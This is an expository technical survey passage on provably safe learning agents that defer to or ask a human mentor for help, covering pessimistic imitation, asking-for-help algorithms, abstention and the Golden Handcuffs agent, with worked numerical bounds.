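The coin example shows that a pessimistic agent can depart from its mentor's behavior in pursuit of reward. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, applied similar ideas to an agent that has no reward and tries only to act as the mentor would. Earlier theory of imitation assumed that the environment restarts after a failure, but this agent has a single run.

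The imitator has a list of possible mentor policies and updates their weights whenever the mentor acts. It ranks the policies by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that policy and all those ranked above it. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept policies assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the mentor with the remaining probability $\theta$.

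Suppose one top policy turns left with probability 70% and right with probability 30%, while another turns each way with probability 50%. The imitator turns left by itself with probability 50%, turns right by itself with probability 30%, and defers with probability 20%. If the 70–30 policy is the mentor's, the car turns right 36% of the time, including the mentor's turns. In general, if the mentor's true policy is among the top ones, the combined system is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as the mentor to take any given action. Here that factor is 1.2, so the upper bound on the probability of turning right is 1.2 times 30%, or 36%, which the car reaches exactly.

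Let $w$ be the prior weight of the mentor's true policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that this policy stays among the top ones forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, and that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad s = \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions. The sum is finite, so deferral becomes rarer, though it may never stop. The cube appears because Bayesian prediction limits the total squared disagreement among the top policies on the data the imitator sees, and it sees the mentor's choice only with probability $\theta_t$.

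To bound the risk of a bad event, they add two conditions. The environment must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it, and the mentor must not behave differently according to who chose the earlier actions. If the mentor acting alone would cause the event within $t$ steps with probability $p$, then the probability that the imitator's run includes it, while the true policy stays among the top ones, is at most roughly

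$$\frac{t^2 s}{(\ln(1/p))^3}$$

for very small $p$. This goes to zero as $p$ does, but extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The agent chooses four features for each recommendation, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client leaves for good if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies, with $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. At first it could hardly act alone, because almost every combination of features was one that some policy on its list would never choose. Over 32,768 steps, which would include about 12,300 recommendations, it deferred about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

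The theorems guarantee much less. If all the policies start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times10^{50}$, while the sum of $\theta_t^3$ over the whole run cannot exceed 32,768. The bound on bad events is uninformative unless $p$ is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. A cruder argument shows that the imitator's probability is at most $2^t p$, because $1+\theta$ is never more than 2. With these numbers, the theorem improves on this cruder bound only for runs of more than $10^{50}$ steps.

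The guarantee is much stronger for events that the mentor would never cause ($p = 0$). The imitator cannot cause them either while the true policy stays among the top ones, and in the restaurant example the chance that the true policy drops out is at most about 5 in a billion. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) later proposed a similar standard for reinforcement learning in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do*: "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

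The imitator's designer has to choose $\alpha$ well below $w$ without knowing the mentor's policy, and Cohen and colleagues give no general method for estimating $w$. A smaller $\alpha$ is safer but leads to more deferral. It can also require more computation, because the imitator has to consult every top policy at each step, and there may be up to $1/\alpha$ of them.

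## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations (2024–2025)

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent needs a weighted list of possible worlds, and the later imitator needs a weighted list of possible mentors. Benjamin Plaut and his co-authors at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for a rule that needs no prior weights and still works when the same situation never occurs twice. Their agent asks for help when its situation is too far from every case in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. It does not estimate reward, and in their model it never observes any.

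### Multiplying the chances of survival

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run is the product of these payoffs, even if the risks at different steps are not independent.

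Averaging the payoffs would hide the danger. If a car has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash on each journey, its average payoff is 0.9999, but its chance of surviving 10,000 journeys is $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or 37%. Its chance of surviving 50,000 journeys is 0.7%.

For an agent's chance of surviving a run of $T$ steps to approach 1 as $T$ grows, its risk per step has to shrink faster than $1/T$. If the risk is $1/\sqrt{T}$ per step, the average loss still goes to zero, but at $T = 10{,}000$ the risk is 1% per step and the chance of surviving every step is about $2\times10^{-44}$. With a risk of $T^{-3/2}$ per step, the agent survives 10,000 steps with probability 99% and a million steps with probability 99.9%.

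Let $x_t$ be the situation at step $t$, $y_t$ the agent's action, $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy and $\mu_t$ the payoff function. The regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

Both products are calculated over the situations the agent meets. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected value of $R_T$ and the query rate to go to zero as $T$ grows. Meeting this goal guarantees little if the mentor is dangerous, because the agent may be as likely to crash as its mentor. They suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe at a task, it may be better not to use an AI for it.

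The agent learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues do not let it see the payoffs, because people can see whether a crash happened but not how likely it was. This makes learning harder, but the agent behaves the same way whatever the payoffs are, so a guarantee for its behaviour covers every payoff function that satisfies the assumptions.

### Local generalization

To act without asking, the agent has to carry over what it learned in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues describe each situation by $n$ numbers, so that any two situations are some distance apart, and assume that for some constant $L$

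$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert .$$

They call this local generalization. The left-hand side compares, in situation $x$, the mentor's action for $x$ with the mentor's action for another situation $x'$. The closer the two situations are, the less the agent can lose in $x$ by taking the mentor's action for $x'$.

For example, suppose $L$ is 0.001 per metre and the mentor braked when the car in front was 20 metres away. If the gap is now 22 metres, braking lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.002 compared with whatever the mentor would do.

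The two situations may differ greatly in danger, as long as the mentor's action in one is nearly as good as the right action in the other. If the mentor drives slowly on both wet and icy roads, the agent can safely copy this behavior from one to the other, even though ice is far more dangerous.

### Why asking rarely fails in general

Plaut and colleagues prove that, even with this assumption, an agent cannot both ask rarely and be safe with every possible mentor. If its query rate goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that for long enough runs, there is a world where the mentor never causes a catastrophe but the agent almost certainly does. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

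To see why, suppose a car faces a million situations, each a random number between 0 and 1, and has to steer left or right in each. The range is split into 20,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which direction is safe there. The mentor knows the results and always steers safely. The wrong direction carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges of a section to 1 in 40,000 in the middle, which is as steep as $L = 1$ allows. On average, a mistake carries a risk of 1 in 80,000.

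The car asks on 1% of steps, once in each of 10,000 sections. In the other 10,000 sections it can only guess, because earlier answers give no information about the remaining coins, and it steers the wrong way about 250,000 times. The risks from these errors add up to 3.1, so the car survives with probability about $e^{-3.1}$, or 4%.

If the agent asks for help on only 0.1% of steps, its chance of surviving in a world of this kind with 2,000 sections is about $3\times10^{-14}$. In general, an agent that asks on a share $q$ of steps can face such a world in which it survives with probability about $e^{-1/(32q)}$, which goes to zero as $q$ does.

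The number of sections in the proof lies between the number of questions and the number of steps. With too few sections, the agent could ask in all of them. With as many sections as steps, each mistake would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with probability at least about $e^{-L/2}$, or 61% for $L=1$.

### When the mentor's policy is simple enough

In the example, the agent fails because the mentor's policy is as complicated as a list of 20,000 coin tosses. The positive theorem assumes that the policy belongs to a class that the agent knows and that is not too complex.

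One measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. For policies with two actions, it is the largest number of situations in which the class allows every combination of actions. Policies of the form "brake if the gap is below $c$ metres" have a VC dimension of 1. At a gap of 15 metres, some of them brake and others do not. But for any two gaps, such as 10 and 20 metres, no policy brakes at the larger gap and not at the smaller. The coin-toss policies have a VC dimension equal to the number of sections, which grows without limit as runs get longer.

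Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and query rate both go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are "$\sigma$-smooth". Situations are $\sigma$-smooth if no set of them is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. This condition stops an adversary from choosing the exact situations that would confuse the agent most.

If an adversary can choose the situations the agent faces, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right and the learner hears the correct answer each time. For the braking rules this number is infinite, because an adversary can keep choosing gaps in the middle of the range where $c$ might still lie. It is finite for any finite list of policies. With 1,024 policies, for example,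 a learner that follows the majority makes at most ten mistakes, since each mistake eliminates at least half the remaining policies.

Learning theorists already knew that either condition makes ordinary online learning possible, where no single mistake is catastrophic. The new theorem shows that either one is also enough when mistakes can be catastrophic, if the agent can ask for help and local generalization holds.

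### The algorithm

The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that predicts the mentor's action, and adds a check. At each step it does the following:

1. The predictor proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the nearest situation on record in which the mentor chose that same action. If it is more than a distance $\varepsilon$ away, the agent asks, does what the mentor says and adds the case to its record.
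3. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action. It also asks at random on a small share of steps, to train the predictor.

The check depends on the proposed action as well as the situation. If the predictor proposes accelerating at a gap of 20 metres, the agent looks for a case where the mentor accelerated at a similar gap. If it finds none, it asks the mentor for help, even if the mentor has often braked at such gaps.

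In their first paper, Plaut and colleagues use a standard predictor called Hedge, which gives each policy a weight and picks one at random according to the weights. When the mentor's answer contradicts a policy, Hedge lowers that policy's weight. Their second paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, allows any predictor that makes few enough mistakes.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the loss from each. The agent acts alone only when the mentor has taken the same action in a situation within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one, so by local generalization the loss from a mistake is at most $L\varepsilon$.

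Suppose that one number between 0 and 1 describes the situation, there are two actions, $L$ is 1, and the mentor follows one of 1,024 known policies. For a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' second paper sets $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and uses about 31,600 random questions. A predictor that received the answer at every step would make at most ten mistakes. The agent's predictor receives it on only 3.2% of steps, so its expected number of mistakes is at most 316. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the agent's risk of catastrophe, so that risk is at most 32% if the mentor's is zero.

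The check itself adds few questions because, for each action, at most 1,000 points in the range can be more than 0.001 apart, so the agent soon runs out of unfamiliar situations. The expected total is at most about 34,000 questions, or 3.4% of steps. For a billion steps, with $\varepsilon$ and the number of random questions adjusted, the risk is at most 5.6% and the query rate is about 0.6%.

In both papers, the settings depend on the planned length of the run. Risk is lower for runs planned to be longer, but within a single run it can only accumulate. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know $T$. The agent plans for some number of steps, then for twice as many, and so on. This works when later success can make up for early losses, which is impossible after a catastrophe. In the example, if the first stage lasts a billion steps, the bounds on the risk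 in successive stages are 5.6%, 4.7%, 4.0% and so on, which add up to 35% over an unlimited run.

### From survival to reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophes might still receive very little reward. In the second paper, Plaut and colleagues extend the guarantee to reward in an environment where the agent's actions determine what happens next. The agent has a single run without resets. There may be infinitely many states, and some may be impossible to reach from others, so the agent could get trapped.

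The comparator also changes. In the survival model, the mentor's actions are evaluated in the situations the agent reaches. Here, regret is the mentor's expected total reward on a separate run from the same initial state, minus the agent's, so early mistakes count against the agent. In Kosoy's two-state example, an agent that enters the trap on its first move has a regret of about $T$ if its mentor avoids the trap.

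The algorithm stays the same, but local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next states. If the agent uses the mentor's action from a nearby state, these probabilities change by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states.

This is enough because the two runs can be compared side by side, with the same random outcomes for as long as possible. While they are in the same state, only a mistake by the agent can separate them, and each mistake does so with probability at most $L\varepsilon$. The chance that they ever separate therefore has the same bound as the risk of catastrophe, which is 32% over a million steps and 5.6% over a billion. After they separate, the agent can lose up to one unit of reward at every step. The regret is therefore at most the number of steps times the chance of separating, plus one unit for each mistake.

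Plaut and colleagues prove that for policies of VC dimension $d$ and $\sigma$-smooth states, the regret is at most of order

$$L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right).$$

The number of questions grows with the same power of $T$, multiplied by a factor that depends on how widely the states are spread. Both are sublinear. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for an infinite number of states that doesn't assume resets or recoverable mistakes. However, an average regret of 5.6% may mean a 5.6% chance of losing almost everything rather than a small loss on every run.

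Since the agent ignores rewards, it cannot try to outperform its mentor. If the mentor is a cautious driver who never overtakes, the agent learns not to overtake. Kosoy's agent can approach the optimal policy, but only if there are finitely many states and the advisor sometimes acts optimally.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If ten numbers describe the state, the exponent is 21/22, and the random questions alone take up 53% of a million steps. With 1,024 possible policies and $L=1$, the bound on the risk of catastrophe falls below 100% only when the run exceeds $10^{22}$ steps. Halving the bound then takes a run about four million times as long. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large $n$, and suggest that a set of recorded examples could remove the need for the agent to cover the whole space with questions.

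Computation is another obstacle. When the policy class is infinite, the predictor uses a finite list of policies that approximates the class. For a VC dimension of 2 and a million steps, the standard bound on the length of this list is about $1.7\times10^{15}$. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

### When two situations look alike

Plaut and colleagues discuss a case in which local generalization could fail. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a doctor would leave the smaller spot alone and operate on the larger one.

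Suppose that leaving the larger spot has a 20% chance of killing the patient and that operating is safe. If size is the only measurement, local generalization requires $L$ to be at least 2 per millimetre. If the mentor's decision changes between 3.00 and 3.01 mm, with the same difference in risk, $L$ must be at least 20. If it changes exactly at 3 mm, no finite $L$ is large enough.

The agent is not given $L$ and detects nothing unusual. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ mm, it treats a 3.01 mm spot as familiar if it has seen the doctor leave a 2.99 mm spot alone. If the predictor also proposes leaving the new spot, the agent does so without asking. The algorithm allows mistakes and relies on each one carrying little risk. In the earlier example, 316 mistakes that each carried a 20% risk would make a catastrophe practically certain.

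Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description of the X-rays would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only the distance from a new case to the nearest relevant one on record, not the description itself. But those distances must already reflect the change at 3 mm. Whoever supplies them needs to know, at least implicitly, where the mentor's decisions change, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn by asking. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect distances, and compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built.

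No description of the state can help if the agent lacks the relevant information. Suppose a wet road and an icy road look identical to the car's camera, and the mentor slows down only on ice, after feeling the steering become lighter. The distance between the two states is zero, so local generalization would require the mentor's wet-road speed to be just as safe on ice. The example also violates the theorem's assumption that the agent observes the full state.

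The assumption cannot be dropped altogether. Plaut and colleagues prove that if every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, an agent that asks rarely cannot be safe in general, even with a finite VC dimension and smooth situations. For example, suppose the mentor brakes only on one stretch that makes up a hundred-thousandth of a road, and the car is at a random point on the road at each of a million steps. The car will be on that stretch about ten times. If it asks 10,000 times without knowing where the stretch is, the chance that any question falls there is at most 10%. Although the mentor's policy is very simple, with a VC dimension of 2, the car will almost certainly reach the stretch before it learns about it.

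### Abstaining instead of asking

As more AI systems come into use, it may be impractical to give each one a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe default. At each step, the agent either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1, but the loss can be arbitrarily large.

For example, a delivery car parked at its depot could accept or decline each trip. A list of numbers describes how each trip differs from those the car was built for, with all zeros for a perfectly familiar trip. Liaw and Plaut assume that accepting a perfectly familiar trip earns a positive reward, and that the reward for accepting changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between trips. The trips are independent draws from one distribution. The comparator makes the better choice on every trip.

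The car can learn how a trip would go only by taking it, and Liaw and Plaut prove two negative results about this kind of learning. The first is that an agent that always commits at the first step, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of trips from the familiar one is infinite. This happens if the reward is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$ and the chance of a trip more than $r$ away is $1/r$, because the rare extreme trips have such large negative rewards.

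The second result describes a setting in which no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee sublinear regret. Every trip is at distance $T$, and committing earns either 1 every time or $1-LT$ every time. The car can find out which only by committing. If it commits even once, it may lose about $LT$, and if it never commits, it may miss a total reward of $T$.

The algorithm therefore declines every trip beyond a distance of $\ln T$. It divides the remaining region into cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$ and keeps an average of the rewards in each. The car accepts trips in a cube until this average is clearly negative, after allowing for noise and variation within the cube, and then declines all later trips in that cube. With one dimension and a million steps, the region extends 13.8 units in each direction and contains about 2,760 intervals.

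Inside this region, the car accepts the first trip in every interval, so it is not cautious. Its safety depends on the radius, which limits the loss on any one trip to roughly $13.8L$.

The regret is at most of order

$$(L+s^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1} + T\,\Pr\left(\lVert x\rVert \ge \ln T\right),$$

where $s$ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward that the car may miss by declining unfamiliar trips. Both terms are sublinear for any fixed distribution of trips, but they can shrink slowly relative to $T$. With one dimension, $L+s^2 = 1$ and no other constants, the first term is larger than the total possible reward until $T$ reaches about 24 million. If the chance of a trip more than $r$ away is $1/r$, the car declines 7% of trips as too unfamiliar when it plans for a million steps, and still declines 3.6% when it plans for a trillion.

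Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in their model is irreparable if the run is long enough. A loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 steps but hardly matters over a billion. The model has no traps, because the car's choice on one trip does not affect the next. It also assumes that abstaining is safe at every step. That holds for a parked car that declines a trip, but a car that stops in the fast lane because it no longer recognizes the road may cause a crash.

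## Golden Handcuffs: handing over below a fixed expected reward (2026)

Plaut and colleagues' agents ignore reward, so they cannot try to outperform their mentors. Mentee and the pessimistic agent can, but their theorems do not bound how long they take to match their mentors. In April 2026, Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen proposed an agent that pursues reward in equally general environments. Their theorem limits how far the agent falls short of its mentors over any finite number of steps. Cohen and Hutter had previously known of no such bound in this setting.

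Golden handcuffs are benefits that an employee would lose by leaving. The Golden Handcuffs agent is similarly discouraged from trying anything new, because it expects to lose far more if the attempt fails than it could gain if it succeeds.

### A penalty that never comes

The agent's true rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. The agent therefore can't rule out that some new action would lead to such a low reward.

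Suppose a car earns 0.9 per step on familiar roads. A new route will earn either 1 per step forever or the worst possible reward forever. If the worst reward is 0, the route is worth trying at any risk below 10%. If the worst reward is −1,000, the risk must be below about 1 in 10,000. A car that earns only 0.1 on familiar roads has more to gain and would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 1,100. The agent therefore becomes more cautious as its rewards improve.

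This agent judges plans by an ordinary Bayesian average over all its models, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent judges them by the worst plausible model. But $-L$ is so low that even an improbable model can dominate this agent's average.

### The algorithm

The agent may have one mentor or several. Let $V^*_\xi(h_{<t})$ be the highest value that any policy has under the agent's mixture $\xi$. Unless a mentor rollout is already under way, the agent does the following at step $t$:

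1. If $V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \le -1$, it lets a mentor choose the action for this step.
2. Otherwise, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor at random and starts a rollout, in which that mentor acts for
$$H(t) = \frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$$
steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best according to $\xi$.

The check in step 1 works because no policy can have a negative value in the true environment, so a negative expected value can come only from the possibility of negative rewards. Suppose the agent expects a reward of 1 at every step, but assigns probability $p$ to the reward being $-L$ from now on. The expected value is then $1-(L+1)p$, which is −1 or lower if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 1{,}000$, the agent defers if even its best plan carries a risk of about 0.2% that this happens. If it has a safer plan, it follows that plan instead.

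A threshold of 0 would not work as well. If the environment actually gives zero reward for a long time, the expected value could stay at or just below 0, and the agent might defer forever.

This check depends only on the agent's own expected reward, whereas Cohen and Hutter's rule depends on whether the mentor would do better. The agent therefore hands over when its expected reward is low enough, even if the mentor faces the same danger. A separate safety theorem also relies on the check and shows that a large enough $L$ keeps the agent from being the first to cause a given simple event.

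The rollouts in step 2 serve a different purpose. They show the agent what its mentors can achieve, which it might never discover by following its own cautious plans. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the schedule gives approximately these figures, leaving aside any safety deferrals:

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of a rollout | Share of steps in rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1% | 230 | 70% |
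| $10^9$ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |
| $10^{15}$ | 0.001% | 576 | 0.6% |

The last column is the length of a rollout divided by the average time between the starts of consecutive rollouts. Near step $10^6$, the agent acts for about 99 steps between rollouts of 230 steps, so the mentor acts about 70% of the time.

For a car that makes ten decisions per second, a million steps take 28 hours and a billion take just over three years. After three years of continuous driving, the human would still be at the wheel a quarter of the time. The Golden Handcuffs agent follows its schedule even if it has nothing left to learn, whereas Mentee asks less when it expects to learn less.

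### The performance theorem

Let $\mathcal{T}_\epsilon$ be the set of mentors that the agent picks with probability at least $\epsilon$ when it starts a rollout. With a single mentor, $\epsilon$ is 1. The agent's shortfall at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \max\left(0,\ \max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}_\epsilon} V^\tau_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\mu(h_{<t})\right),$$

where $V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\mu$ is the value of the agent's whole policy, including its deferrals. The comparator is whichever mentor would do best by taking over now and keeping control. An agent that outperforms all its mentors has a shortfall of zero and gets no credit for the difference.

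Let $D = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. Ebtekar and Cohen state that for every $T$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^2\right] \le \tfrac{D}{4}\,T^{2/3}\ln T + 12\,T^{1/3}D^2(L+1)^2 + 8D^3\ln\tfrac{1}{w_\mu}\,L(L+1)^2 + 4\,T^{2/3}\ln\tfrac{1}{w_\mu}\left(\tfrac{L+2}{\epsilon}\right)^2 + 6\,T^{2/3}(L+1)^2.$$

From left to right, the terms cover these sources of loss:

- The time spent in rollouts. The proof assumes the largest possible shortfall, 1, at each of these steps. With several mentors, for example, the wrong one may be in control.
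- Interruptions by future rollouts. The agent plans as if it will never hand over, so a rollout can leave a plan half finished.
- Interruptions by future safety deferrals, which can spoil a plan in the same way.
- Wrong predictions, especially about what the mentors would achieve. The agent tests its predictions about a mentor only when it starts a rollout with that mentor.
- The future beyond the end of a rollout, about which the rollout provides no evidence.

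The sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\ln T$, so their average goes to zero. The sum of the shortfalls grows no faster than $T^{5/6}\sqrt{\ln T}$, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In this sense, the agent has sublinear regret against its best mentor.

The exponent in the rollout schedule balances time spent in rollouts against the learning term. If the agent starts rollouts with probability $t^{-a}$, the time spent in them grows roughly like $T^{1-a}$, while the learning term grows like $T^{2a}$. These exponents are equal when $a = 1/3$. Rollouts become longer over time so that the discounted weight of rewards after a rollout ends, $\gamma^{H(t)}$, is at most $t^{-1/6}$. Near step $10^6$, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a rollout covers 90% of the discounted future.

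A second part of the theorem covers an infinite list of mentors. The expected number of steps on which some mentor would beat the agent by at least $\epsilon$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$. This count includes only mentors with a probability of at least $\epsilon/\ln T$ of being picked, but the cutoff falls as $T$ grows, so every mentor with a positive probability is eventually included.

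These guarantees are about averages, so they are weaker in one respect than Mentee's. Mentee's value must eventually be close to or above the mentor's at every step, but the Golden Handcuffs agent may keep making mistakes in situations that become rare enough. Suppose the agent drives a car that crosses one kind of bridge only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. By step $10^{12}$ it has crossed 40 times, and a large shortfall at each crossing would hardly affect the average. The expected number of crossings with the mentor in control stays finite however long the car runs, so the agent may never learn how the mentor handles these bridges.

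As with Mentee, the comparator starts from the agent's current position, so a disaster adds to the sum only in the steps before it, when a mentor could still have avoided it. Each of those steps adds at most 1.

### Why safety deferrals are limited

The proof begins by limiting how often the agent can expect negative rewards that never come. Suppose two forecasters predict every observation and reward, the first using the mixture $\xi$ and the second using $\xi$ but assuming that the next reward will not be negative. If $\xi$ gives probability $\alpha$ to a negative reward, the second forecaster gives every other outcome $1/(1-\alpha)$ times the probability that the first does. Each time the reward is not negative, the probability that the second forecaster has given to the whole history therefore grows by this factor relative to the first's.

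These gains are limited because the second forecaster cannot do better on average than someone who knows the true probabilities, and the mixture's total log score is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ below that person's. The expected sum of $-\ln(1-\alpha)$ over all steps is therefore at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Since $\alpha$ is never larger than $-\ln(1-\alpha)$, the same limit applies to the expected sum of the $\alpha$s. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the limit is 69.3, so the agent could give a 1% probability to an immediate negative reward at most about 6,900 times on average.

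For rewards $s$ steps ahead, the limit is $s\ln(1/w_\mu)$. Ebtekar and Cohen obtain it by splitting the predictions into $s$ interleaved series. In each series, the agent makes its next prediction only after seeing the outcome of the last one, so the previous argument applies.

Now suppose that the agent's best expected value is −1 or lower. No reward is below $-L$, so the average probability of negative rewards over the discounted future must be at least $1/L$. Summed over the agent's lifetime, these averages have an expected total of at most

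$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i(i+1)\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

Each safety deferral uses up at least $1/L$ of this total. The expected number of safety deferrals is therefore at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

This result covers the agent's entire lifetime and holds whoever is acting. It does not restrict when the agent defers, so an agent that has not deferred for years may still do so tomorrow.

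The limit can be nearly tight. Suppose $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.99$, and the agent normally receives a reward of 1. It believes that, for the first 3.4 million steps, each step brings a 1 in 49,000 chance that all rewards will become −1,000 forever, whatever anyone does. The danger does not exist, but the prior gives its absence a weight of only about $2^{-100}$. The best expected value is then about −1.04 for nearly the whole period. The condition for a safety deferral holds on about 3.4 million steps, roughly half the maximum, even though the mentor can do nothing about the imagined danger.

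### What the rollouts teach

The agent also has to predict what its mentors would achieve. Before each step on which it is free to act, it has a probability of at least $\epsilon t^{-1/3}$ of starting a rollout in which mentor $\tau$ takes over for the next $H(t)$ steps. If it predicts the result of that rollout poorly, its prediction of its own future must also be wrong, by at least $\epsilon t^{-1/3}$ times the error about the mentor.

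A Bayesian agent can make only a limited total error about the future it actually experiences. This also limits its errors about the mentor, but less tightly. Since the bound is on squared errors, the proof divides it by the square of $\epsilon T^{-1/3}$, which produces the factor $T^{2/3}/\epsilon^2$ in the theorem. With ten equally likely mentors, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and the learning term is 100 times as large as with one mentor.

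However, Ebtekar and Cohen's proof is mistaken here because it applies a limit on one-step prediction errors to predictions of the entire future, where the limit does not hold. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) gives the standard result that the expected sum of squared errors in one-step predictions is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$.

For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to two environments that both pay 1 at each of the first 1,000 steps. The true one then continues to pay 1, while the other pays 0. Until their rewards differ, the agent gives a probability of one half to a future that will not happen. The squared error of its long-range prediction is therefore 0.25 at each of these steps, or about 250 in total, although $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ is only 0.69. Its one-step predictions are wrong only once, at step 1,001.

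The theorem can be repaired by multiplying the learning term by $H(T)/2$ and replacing $(L+1)^2$ in the last term with $(L+2)^2$. For predictions $n$ steps ahead, the sum of squared errors is at most $\tfrac{n}{2}\ln(1/w_\mu)$, because a surprise at one step can affect at most $n$ earlier predictions. The proof needs predictions only as far ahead as the longest rollout, which lasts $H(T)$ steps. Since $H(T)$ grows like $\ln T$, the bound is still of order $T^{2/3}\ln T$, but its constants are much larger.

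### The agent between deferrals

The remaining argument compares the mentor's true value with the agent's:

$$V^\tau_\mu \approx V^\tau_\xi \le V^*_\xi \approx V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\xi \approx V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\mu .$$

This argument is the same as the one for Mentee, except for the step from $V^*_\xi$ to $V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\xi$. The scheduled rollouts make the agent's predictions about the mentor accurate.

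In the middle, $V^*_\xi$ is the value of following the best plan forever, while $V^{\mathrm{GH}}_\xi$ accounts for handovers. Between handovers, the agent follows the best plan exactly. If it hands over $s$ steps from now, it loses at most $(L+1)\gamma^s$, because values range from $-L$ to 1 and the loss starts only after $s$ steps.

Rollouts cause less and less of this loss because they become less frequent. For safety deferrals, limiting how often they occur is not enough. The agent's expected value also falls if it merely believes that it will soon have to defer. Ebtekar and Cohen therefore extend the earlier count to the agent's predictions of its own deferrals. Over the agent's lifetime, the expected sum of the probabilities that its value will be −1 or lower $s$ steps later is at most

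$$L\left(s+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The agent can therefore expect too many future deferrals for a while, but not forever.

### Numbers for one mentor

The figures below illustrate the bounds for one mentor, $\gamma = 0.99$, $L = 1{,}000$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$. They come from the formulas, not from experiments.

The expected number of safety deferrals is at most

$$\frac{1{,}000}{0.01}\times 69.3 \approx 6.9\text{ million}.$$

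For the car that makes ten decisions per second, this is eight days of driving. Each additional bit in the description of the true environment raises the limit by about 69,000 deferrals, so if the environment took 1,000 bits to describe instead of 100, the limit would be 69 million.

Most of the mentor's work comes from the rollouts, because the limit on safety deferrals stops growing while the number of rollout steps keeps increasing. Near step $10^{12}$, rollouts take up 4% of all steps.

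The performance bound is much less encouraging. For large $T$, Ebtekar and Cohen's formula divided by $T$ is approximately

$$\frac{2.84\times10^8}{T^{1/3}} .$$

The average squared shortfall cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative until $T$ is about $2\times10^{25}$. The bound falls below 0.01 only after about $2\times10^{31}$ steps. A car that made a billion decisions per second would need more than 700 trillion years to get there. The learning term accounts for 98% of the bound. With the correction to the proof, the required number of steps rises to about $10^{40}$.

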